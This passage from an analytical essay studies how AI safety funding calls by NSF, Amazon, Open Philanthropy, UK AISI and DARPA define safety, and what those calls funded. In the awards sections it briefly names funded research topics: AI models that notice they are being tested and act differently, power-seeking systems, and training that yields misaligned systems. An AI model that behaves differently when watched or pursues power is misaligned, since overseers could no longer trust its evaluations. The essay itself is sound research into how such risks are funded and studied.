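A joint call's definition of AI safety could match its co-funder's interests even if the co-funder had no influence on the text. For example, an agency might plan research on fairness, privacy, assurance and energy use, and then look for a partner for each. If it finds partners only for fairness and assurance and drops the other two topics, every joint call will match its partner.

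Prior agreement is the most convincing explanation for the fairness programme. Amazon already funded fairness research through its own awards, which NSF recommended to applicants as a separate source of money. Other companies had similar interests. The Intercept (2019) listed the programme alongside other corporate projects, including Facebook's tool for finding bias and IBM's fairness software. NSF could probably have found another company to pay for much the same call.

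There is some evidence that NSF would have wanted the programme even without a partner. In the call, it cited two events that took place before the partnership was announced: a 2017 forum on machine learning held by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, and a 2018 workshop at which computer scientists drew up a research agenda on fairness. But NSF already had a partner when it chose these references, and it would have had reason to cite respectable precedents in any case.

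Amazon was also looking for a role. In a letter to NSF about the government's AI research plan, Block (2018), a policy manager at Amazon Web Services, offered the company as a partner to the whole federal government. The offer was too general to show that Amazon proposed fairness. The launch announcement shares several sentences with NSF's call, almost word for word, but either side could have drafted them, so it doesn't show who proposed fairness either.

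The 2023 call looks more like a compromise, a document that neither NSF nor Open Philanthropy would have been likely to write alone. Open Philanthropy's support seems to have helped create the programme, and the call's opening pages include ideas from AI safety researchers. NSF kept control of selection and asked for a kind of evidence that its existing researchers knew how to produce.

Co-funders had the most influence on the multi-agent call, where three of them supplied the ideas. They set up the programme together, so the question of whether they captured an agency's programme hardly applies. For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute based the agenda largely on its own staff's interests, and the project's purpose was already clear when later partners joined.

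Knowing who the co-funder is therefore helps predict what a call will cover, but doesn't reliably show who decided it. Open Philanthropy's two calls suggest that who runs the competition matters at least as much as who co-funds it.

### Documents that would decide

Dated drafts of the 2023 call, with comments from each partner, would be the most useful evidence. If NSF drafted the four required sections before it spoke to Open Philanthropy, the agency was using the partnership to fund something it already wanted. If the rule about standard performance measures first appeared in Open Philanthropy's comments, the co-funder shaped one of the parts that constrained applicants most.

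The main uncertainty about the fairness programme is who suggested the subject, so the earliest correspondence would be more useful than the drafts. If Amazon offered money for AI research in general and NSF replied with a plan for fairness, that would suggest the subject came from NSF. If Amazon limited its offer to fairness from the start, that would suggest it came from Amazon, unless NSF already had its own plan.

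The partners' formal agreements would show whether a co-funder could veto the text or withdraw its money if the scope changed. A partner with a veto might never need to use it, because the agency would avoid proposing anything the partner was sure to reject.

Records of failed partnerships would help to show whether co-funders influenced the definitions in these calls or simply agreed with them. For example, if NSF had offered Amazon a programme on privacy and Amazon had refused, the company would have affected what NSF funded without editing any call.

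## Does the definition follow the government and the date?

NSF's partners changed over the same years as government policy and AI itself, so the definitions might match the co-funders only because of timing. If calls mainly reflect the policy and technology of their year, NSF would have written much the same fairness call in 2019 with any partner.

### Fairness under two presidents

In the 2021 fairness call, NSF cited the federal government's plan for AI research, updated in 2019. NSF said the call aligned with one of the plan's eight strategies, which was to understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, partly by making systems fairer and more transparent.

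The plan is weak evidence that policy determined the subject. The government published the update in June 2019, after NSF's 10 May deadline for first-round letters of intent, so NSF had already chosen fairness. The plan's 2016 edition contained the same strategy, and NSF may have been following that edition. But both editions also had a strategy on the safety and security of AI systems, which NSF could have cited just as easily for a call on assurance.

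The party in power doesn't explain the subject either. NSF opened the programme during Donald Trump's first term and repeated it in 2021 under Joe Biden, with the same partner, the same expected budget and almost the same argument about acceptance. The 2021 text has more on social bias and participation, which fits the change of president, but the list of topics had probably begun to grow in 2020.

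### What changed in Washington in 2025

Trump's second administration took a very different view of such research. In a statement of priorities on 18 April 2025, NSF (2025) said it would not prioritize projects whose impact was limited to subgroups defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex. It returned proposals that didn't fit, sometimes after reviewers had written their reports. NSF said there was no list of words to avoid.

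Fairness research could still qualify. NSF allowed studies of protected groups if the protected characteristic was intrinsic to the research question, the study was not about who takes part in science, and it filled an important gap in knowledge. A team that tested a speech recognizer on every common American accent could argue that its results would help everyone, which would be harder for a team that used the same method to study only the errors affecting one ethnic group.

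NSF also ended existing awards, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation. FASEB's *Washington Update* (2025), a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, reported over 400 terminations within days. Many of these awards had appeared in an October 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz. The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that the total had passed 1,700 by late May. About 1,100 of these came from the directorates for education and for the social sciences. NSF reinstated 114 awards after a court order in June.

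No award from the fairness programme appears in these accounts. The AI researcher in Miller and Zimmer's New York Times report, *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*, lost a grant on AI literacy and suspected that the word "misinformation" in its abstract was the reason. The fairness awards would also be a poor test of the new policy. The last deadline was in August 2021 and projects ran for up to three years, so most had probably finished or nearly finished.

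The effect on a call's text is clearer in NSF's responsible technology programme. In April 2025, NSF added the phrase "all Americans" to that call, and the phrase also appears in the statement of priorities. NSF changed its description of who should benefit much more than it changed the research it asked for.

NIST went further in March 2025, when it revised its agreement with members of an AI safety research consortium. It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to a Wired article reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described the change more strongly, as an instruction to remove the three terms from the scientists' objectives.

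NIST sent the agreement to existing members, so new partners can't explain the new wording. This makes the agreement a useful test, even though it is not a grant call. NIST also dropped "safety" and "fairness" together, so the government was not choosing one of the definitions over the other.

Much of the work continued under new names. The government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, as FedScoop reported, and in May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name too. NIST said the consortium would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. Yet it restarted a task group on chemical and biological security, and asked another to find remedies for misinformation and for models' vulnerability to attack.

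The White House also asked for new research on problems that safety researchers study. Its AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, and the plan's three research topics became the headings of AI Forge, which opened eleven months later. The 2025 plan is much stronger evidence of government influence than the 2019 plan, because it came before the call and was specific enough to be used as its outline.

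A later order probably had less effect, because DARPA had already settled AI Forge's first challenges at a workshop in January 2026. Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, the month AI Forge opened, and it treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That sounds similar to AI Forge.

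### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the legal definition stayed the same. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Federal usage of "Super Intelligence" therefore includes spam filters, whereas AI researchers normally keep the word for systems far more capable than people.

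The order does not change existing grants or earlier documents. In its client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expected agencies to start using the new term in solicitations.

Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. NIST renamed a web page from 2017 *Super intelligence* within a day of the order. In November it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using AI. NSF's web page is also now titled *Super Intelligence*, but its link to current funding still searches for "artificial intelligence". On the AI Forge site, GovSignals uses the standards centre's new name but keeps "AI" in the names of three of the four research thrusts.

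The order has so far changed the term used for federal research, but not what any of the five calls treats as a failure. Someone who tracked the field by counting words could wrongly conclude that US federal agencies had dropped AI safety for superintelligence in the autumn of 2026. California's state agencies would seem to have stayed with AI safety, because Governor Gavin Newsom ordered them to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

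### Britain's move from safety to security

The UK changed its vocabulary at about the same time as the US. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance called for less regulation, and neither the US nor the UK signed its declaration (Fortune, 2025). Days later Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later, in a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected what the team had always worked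 on. His department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said the government had earlier promised to tackle a range of harms to people and society through the agency. He said it was unclear who would now do so.

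The institute's first grant programme offers some evidence for both accounts. The institute announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and ran them with UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of research. It says the programme was meant to make society more resilient to AI-related risks. Applicants could study how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings, and the institute chose 20 projects. Bias isn't among the stated objectives, which fits Kyle's account. But the objectives are much wider than security, which supports Birtwistle's.

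Three weeks after its name changed, the institute opened its Challenge Fund. The institute mentioned the same sectors as before (finance, healthcare and energy), but now described the research as tackling four "critical AI security challenges" and gave cyberattacks and misuse as examples. If most hospitals in a region used the same AI system to sort emergency patients, for example, researchers on a systemic safety project might have studied how a failure would affect waiting times across the region. Researchers on a Challenge Fund project would more naturally study how an attacker could manipulate the system, although the institute still listed failures among the risks.

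The Alignment Project followed in July 2025. It would have been hard to predict from the February announcement, which listed only risks from people misusing AI. But in his statement to Parliament, Kyle added that risks might come "from the models themselves". The security label was evidently broad enough to cover alignment research, and it may also explain why the institute defined the project's scope by threats to "collective security".

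### What the technology explains

AI changed at least as much as policy did over these years.

| Date | Call | Policy | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | Fairness in AI, first round | US government updates its research plan in June | Face recognition, speech recognition, software that supports decisions |
| Summer 2021 | Fairness in AI, last round | Biden's first year in office | Fluent language models, used mainly by developers |
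| February 2023 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Biden still in office | ChatGPT, released three months earlier |
| 2024 | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Seoul summit; Labour wins the UK election | Chatbots in general use |
| March and July 2025 | Challenge Fund; Alignment Project | UK renames its institute; White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Early commercial agents that browse the web and write code |
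| June 2026 | AI Forge; multi-agent call | US order on AI and security | Agents that work on long tasks, sometimes in teams |
| October 2026 | AI Forge, second cycle | "Super Intelligence" order | Systems that do part of the work of AI research |

The systems a call covers largely reflect the technology of the time. In 2021, NSF's examples were software for face recognition, speech and language, especially where institutions used it to support decisions. Both calls of June 2026 cover groups of agents, which hardly anyone was selling in 2021. In October 2026, DARPA added a question about controlling AI that carries out its own research.

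The 2023 call came soon after ChatGPT's release, but chatbots probably did not prompt it. Hendrycks says the negotiations had taken a year, so they began well before the release.

The Alignment Project is a better example of a call that fit the time of its launch. Transformer noted that the UK launched it a week after the White House asked for similar research. A week is too short for either government to have copied the other's plan. They had different politics and partners, but both wanted work on interpretability and control. The most likely reason is that they shared a view of where AI was heading, although they may also have listened to the same companies and researchers.

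The technology is much less useful for predicting which failure a funder will choose. An agent that screens job applicants can discriminate just as an older hiring program could, so fairness remained relevant when agents arrived. In 2021, when NSF and Amazon were asking for research on fairness, Open Philanthropy's call was about highly capable systems that might seek power. Both calls came from American funders that had seen the same advances.

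### Why so few cases can't separate the causes

Some pairs of calls keep one possible cause roughly constant while another changes.

| Pair | Same in both | Different | Change in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI, 2019 and 2021 | NSF, Amazon | President, technology | More on social bias; same failure |
| Responsible technology, 2024 and 2025 | NSF, the programme | President | New description of who benefits; same main aims |
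| AI Forge, first and second cycles | DARPA, NSF, president | A few months of AI progress | New question on automated research; separate thrust for assurance |
| Challenge Fund and Alignment Project | Institute, government, year | Partners, purpose of the programme | Misuse and attacks in one, misaligned systems in the other |
| AI Forge and the multi-agent call | Month | Funders, country | Military reliability in one, harm from networks of agents in the other |

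When the same organizations issued a new version of a call, they changed it only modestly, even after an election. Calls that different groups of funders issued at about the same time cover quite different failures. On this evidence, a call's definition of AI safety depends more on the organizations behind it than on its date.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, agencies usually revise an old call instead of starting again, so two versions will look alike whatever has happened in politics. Second, no pair of calls differs only in the partner. The UK institute ran the Challenge Fund without naming a co-funder, but it may have given the Alignment Project a different subject simply to keep the two programmes from overlapping.

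The comparison between NSF's own calls has a deeper problem. Suppose each call is scored by the share of its topics that concern fairness, and NSF's 2021 call with Amazon scores 60% while its 2023 call with Open Philanthropy scores zero. The table also includes two calls that NSF never issued, and all the scores are invented.

| NSF call | If the partner matters most | If the year matters most |
|---|---|---|
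| With Amazon, 2021 (issued) | 60% | 60% |
| With Amazon, 2023 (never issued) | 50% | 10% |
| With Open Philanthropy, 2021 (never issued) | 10% | 50% |
| With Open Philanthropy, 2023 (issued) | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, a change of partner lowers the score by 50 points and two years lower it by 10. In the right-hand column, the two effects are swapped. Both columns give the same scores for the two calls that exist, so reading those documents more closely can't show which column is right. Adding AI Forge doesn't help, because the partner, the year and the administration all changed at once.

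### A comparison that would work

To measure a partner's effect, a researcher would need pairs of calls that one agency issued in the same year with different partners, preferably under the same programme officers. The researcher could remove the partners' names and ask readers who didn't know the calls to say which partner backed which call. A reader who guessed would get one pair right half the time, but five pairs right only once in 32 attempts. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the partners had influenced the texts or chosen calls they already liked.

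NSF's 2023 call for AI research institutes may contain some of the material, since five partners joined it. If NSF's records showed which partner paid for each theme, the themes could be treated as separate calls from the same agency and year.

Measuring the effect of the date requires calls from the same agency and partner over many years. NSF and Amazon came closest, with three rounds between 2019 and 2021. They stopped before general chatbots arrived and almost four years before NSF changed its priorities, so nobody can compare their definition of fairness before and after either event.

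## What was funded, and does wording change research?

A list of awards shows what a funder paid for, as opposed to what it hoped to receive when it wrote the call. Most of the evidence on awards comes from three of the five calls. AI Forge listed no active projects after its first cycle closed, and the multi-agent funders planned to make their decisions in autumn 2026.

### The fairness awards

The table below counts the 11 fairness awards announced by NSF (2021) and the 13 announced by NSF (2022). It leaves out ten awards from the first round. An award goes in the first row if its title or summary concerns bias or unfairness in an AI system itself, whatever else it covers. Each remaining award goes in the row that matches its main purpose.

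| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or unfairness in an AI system | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| AI as a tool against unfairness elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AI that people can understand or rely on | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three-quarters of the awards therefore match the centre of the call's definition. One or two could belong in a different row. For example, the summary of a 2021 project on personnel selection doesn't make clear whether the bias is in the software or the employer's habits.

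Amazon's research website, Amazon Science, published the abstracts of the 2022 awards. In a typical one, researchers at the University of Illinois planned to judge speech recognizers by whether they work for every group of users, including people with regional accents or severe disabilities. One set of tests would show which groups a recognizer serves badly, and another would find the speech sounds that cause errors. Another typical project, at Michigan State University, is about how much useful information a face recognition system has to lose when developers remove the information that could lead to discrimination.

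A more surprising award went to Duke University for a project on treating critically ill patients at risk of seizures. The researchers match each treated patient with similar untreated ones to estimate the treatment's effect, then produce rules that doctors can follow and check. The abstract mentions trust and interpretability but not unfair treatment of any group. It would be hard to guess from the programme's title that this project qualified, though NSF's list of topics included transparency and explainability.

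An award to Bowling Green State University gives some support to the concern that the programme might pay for winning acceptance. The researchers wanted to explain the risk scores that juvenile courts use, partly because unclear scores can reduce families' "buy-in" to the recommended intervention. But they also planned to check whether the scores work equally well for boys and girls and for different racial groups, so the project could expose a bad system as well as persuade families to accept it. None of the 24 summaries includes a plan to study whether an agency should use AI for a decision at all.

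The 13 amounts that Amazon Science lists for 2022 add up to about $6.3 million, although the awards were worth up to $9.5 million. Ten of them are below the call's $600,000 minimum. The list probably leaves out Amazon's share, as NSF's own list does. If so, Amazon contributed at most about a third of the total.

### Robots, vehicles and language models

NSF announced 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects in 2023, worth $10.9 million. This table sorts them by the kind of system they aim to make safe. Projects whose summaries name no particular system are in the last row.

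| System | Projects |
|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 5 |
| Generative AI | 2 |
| Power systems | 1 |
| Learning methods for no particular system | 3 |

Fuller descriptions show that two doubtful cases do concern autonomous machines. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid, and GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* concerns a system that must navigate an unknown environment. One of the three general projects, on reinforcement learning, also includes robotics specialists. A more generous count would include it, bringing the number of projects on autonomous machines to six.

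One typical award went to the University of Virginia for stress-testing the software of self-driving cars. The researchers planned to generate rare but realistic situations in which a car might fail, then change the software to prevent those failures. Another went to a team led from the University of Illinois. Tucker, writing for the university's mechanical engineering department, describes a design that transfers control between a high-performance learned component and a more dependable conventional one. For instance, if the learned part of a drone's controller behaved oddly in a gust of wind, the conventional part could take over.

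No project summary has unintended goals as its stated subject, but the two on generative AI come closest. Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurance that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois wanted to verify and enforce constraints on what AI systems generate. In one sentence of its summary, the second team promises to prevent discrimination, align AI with human values and build public trust, which are aims from three different definitions.

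The call allowed for more of this work than NSF funded. It covered general models and invited researchers to inspect the internal logic of learned systems, but none of the 11 summaries mentions doing this. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so some projects may include it anyway. If Open Philanthropy hoped its $5 million would pay for research on language models, it got relatively little in the first round.

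The second round had a deadline in January 2024, and there seems to be no comparable announcement of its results. Talks at the programme's 2025 workshop suggest that the emphasis on control and verification continued. One award probably comes from the second round, because it is missing from the 2023 list. It appears in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a page on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems.

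### The alignment grants

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It says the grants came to more than £27 million, or around £450,000 each on average.

This count covers only seven of the 60 projects. UK AISI described three when it announced the awards, and recipients' institutions publicized the other four. Two of the seven concern how training produces good or bad behaviour, and two are by economists who study incentives and interaction. The other three concern data on human preferences, models that notice they are being tested, and a new design for a safer AI system. All seven fit the call, but the institute and the universities chose which projects to publicize, so the proportions are not a reliable guide to the other 53.

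The project on testing is typical. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, said the grant would support five researchers full time for two years to study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford is more theoretical. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, it aims to build a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk.

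One surprising grant went to a Stanford project on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimizers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on an optimizer whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance. The multi-agent call excluded work intended mainly to make agents more capable, so a reviewer for that call would probably have questioned this test.

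Calls with different labels can also fund very similar projects. Schmidt Sciences' list of grants in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes a project called "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models". The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching, so the project appears to address much the same question as the one in Tübingen.

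### Do targeted calls redirect scientists?

The funded projects mostly fit the calls' definitions, but this could happen even if no researcher changed direction. If a funder asks for research on robot safety, the people who already study robot safety will apply.

The best estimate of how much funding changes what scientists study comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls on specified topics from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to ACSH, a science advocacy group, the data cover 2002 to 2009, and Myers measured how similar a scientist's earlier work was to a call by how much terminology their abstracts shared with it. Myers estimated how the decision to apply depended on this similarity and on the money available, allowing for the fact that a call is less attractive if many rivals are likely to apply.

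Scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work. In the abstract of an early version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers reports that persuading a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a change of that size small in practice. Myers gives no figure in the published abstract but still concludes that the costs of switching are large.

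The assurance awards of 2023 averaged about $1 million each over three or four years, or $250,000 to $330,000 a year, often shared between universities. If computer scientists were as hard to move to a new topic as medical researchers, the awards would have moved very few. They may be easier to move, because a theorist has no laboratory to re-equip and can often apply the same mathematics to a new problem. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI safety.

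A call can be good value even if it redirects almost no researchers. Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than offset the grants' extra cost. An early version of the paper was less favourable, putting the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research at about the same level.

Interview studies give a different impression, because they pick up changes that are too small or gradual to appear in a decision to apply. The sociologist Grit Laudel compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities in *The art of getting funded*. The physicists adapted their research to the money available, which affected its content, including how innovative it was. Leading scientists adapted differently from the rest. Laudel thought the findings would hold in other fields that need expensive resources. That would include training large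 models but probably not proving theorems about debate.

*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* reports something similar among biomedical researchers at a Danish university, who felt considerable pressure to adapt as money became concentrated on specialities that interested private funders. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) cites earlier evidence that researchers who depend on competitive grants fit their plans to funding programmes and avoid risky projects.

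The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A physicist might refuse to change subjects for one large grant, but shift a little with each application and be doing quite different work ten years later. It is hard to tell from interviews how much of that shift the funder caused, because researchers also follow new discoveries and their own interests.

Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, distinguishes four kinds of response. Researchers can adapt the content of their research, but they can also try to change the funding environment, find other ways of acquiring money, or use the money they have differently. For example, a robotics team that gets an assurance grant may spend part of it on the work it was already doing.

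### When old work gets a new name

Relabelling happens when researchers use the language of a new call to describe work they would have done anyway. Suppose a funder makes ten awards for AI assurance. Six teams would have done the same work with a robotics grant, two extend an existing project, and two start something new. The call has created only two of the ten projects and enlarged two others. Someone who compared the list of awards with the call would greatly overestimate how much the call's definition changed the research.

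The six relabelled projects may still be useful. They may leave robotics money for other teams, and the new grant might require tests that the old one didn't. But the benefit would come from the extra money or the required tests rather than from a new research subject.

Language from the calls does appear in the awards. The abstract on the CPS-VO site opens with several phrases from NSF's call, including the criticism of "pointwise" testing that NSF probably adapted from Hendrycks and his colleagues. This borrowing shows that the applicants read the call carefully, as one would expect, but it doesn't show whether they changed their plans.

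Funders can add to the problem by influencing how proposals are written. Under the UK AI Security Institute's rules, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks revising their proposals with a sponsor from the institute. The institute says its staff helped them explain more clearly how the research would make a difference. This could improve a project, but it also makes the final text a poor record of what the applicants originally wanted to do.

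A researcher's earlier work is better evidence. Ganguli is listed under interpretability among the recipients of Good Ventures' 2022 alignment funding, so the optimizer project didn't bring him into the field. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, look more like newcomers. Their award is for applying the economics of rules and information to AI, for example by studying what a system should remember or forget. But by 2005 they had published on designing rules that remain effective under uncertainty, and the call invited applicants to apply that kind of work to alignment. They seem to have brought their existing tools to a new problem, which may be the cheapest way for a funder to change what researchers study.

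Relabelling can also hide research that a call supported. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) credit the NSF and Amazon fairness programme with part of the funding for *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, a paper on alignment. Co-author Shiri Dori-Hacohen leads a 2022 fairness award on biased medical information.

The paper measures misalignment as the chance that two agents, chosen at random from a group of people and machines, have incompatible goals. In one example, a shop's recommendation system tries to get each customer to spend more. For each pair among the customer, the shop and the system, Kierans and colleagues multiply the degree of conflict by the importance the two attach to the matter, and average the three results. Their illustrative numbers give a misalignment score of 0.09 for groceries, where everyone benefits from a quick order, and 0.42 for household goods, where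 the system encourages purchases the customer later regrets. The customer can therefore be aligned with the system in one part of the shop and misaligned with it in another.

Anyone counting award titles would class this research as fairness. It probably didn't begin with the award, because Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already presented the idea in a talk that March, using a shopping app as an example. The method comes from a 2017 model of controversy that Dori-Hacohen helped develop. The fairness money may have supported an existing interest that was absent from the programme's definition.

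A researcher would have to look past the abstracts to tell new work from relabelled work. They could compare the methods, data and citations in a team's papers before and after the grant. Shared vocabulary would be a misleading measure, because a team that only copied the call's terms would appear to have moved its research towards the call. Myers largely avoided this problem by using abstracts that scientists had published earlier.

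A second approach is to follow unsuccessful applicants. UK AISI shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund. The grants probably changed little if most of those teams carry out the same projects with other money, but were probably important if the teams return to their old subjects. The funded teams may have been stronger to begin with, so the fairest comparison would be between proposals that reviewers scored almost equally.

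### Proposals nobody sees

An award list can't show whether a funder preferred a subject or received more good proposals about it. This matters for interpreting the generative AI projects in the 2023 assurance round. Suppose NSF received 66 proposals (an invented number) for its 11 awards.

| | Few proposals on generative AI | Many proposals on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2 of 6 funded (33%) | 2 of 36 funded (6%) |
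| Everything else | 9 of 60 funded (15%) | 9 of 30 funded (30%) |

In the first case, proposals on generative AI were funded at a higher rate than the rest, but few were submitted. In the second, NSF rejected nearly all of them. The published list would be the same in both cases. Even the success rates wouldn't prove that reviewers had a preference, since one group of proposals might have been weaker.

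Christoph Grimpe found that scientists tend to specialize in certain kinds of grant, and warned that stated criteria may differ from what funders actually support. Both are possible here. Verification researchers already knew how to write NSF proposals, while some alignment researchers may never have applied there.

NSF could check the first part of this from its own records of declined proposals, but there is no record of the proposals that researchers never wrote. An interpretability team might have read the four required sections, found that it couldn't define safe behaviour precisely enough, and decided not to apply. To learn how many teams did this, a funder would have to ask researchers who read the call but didn't apply.
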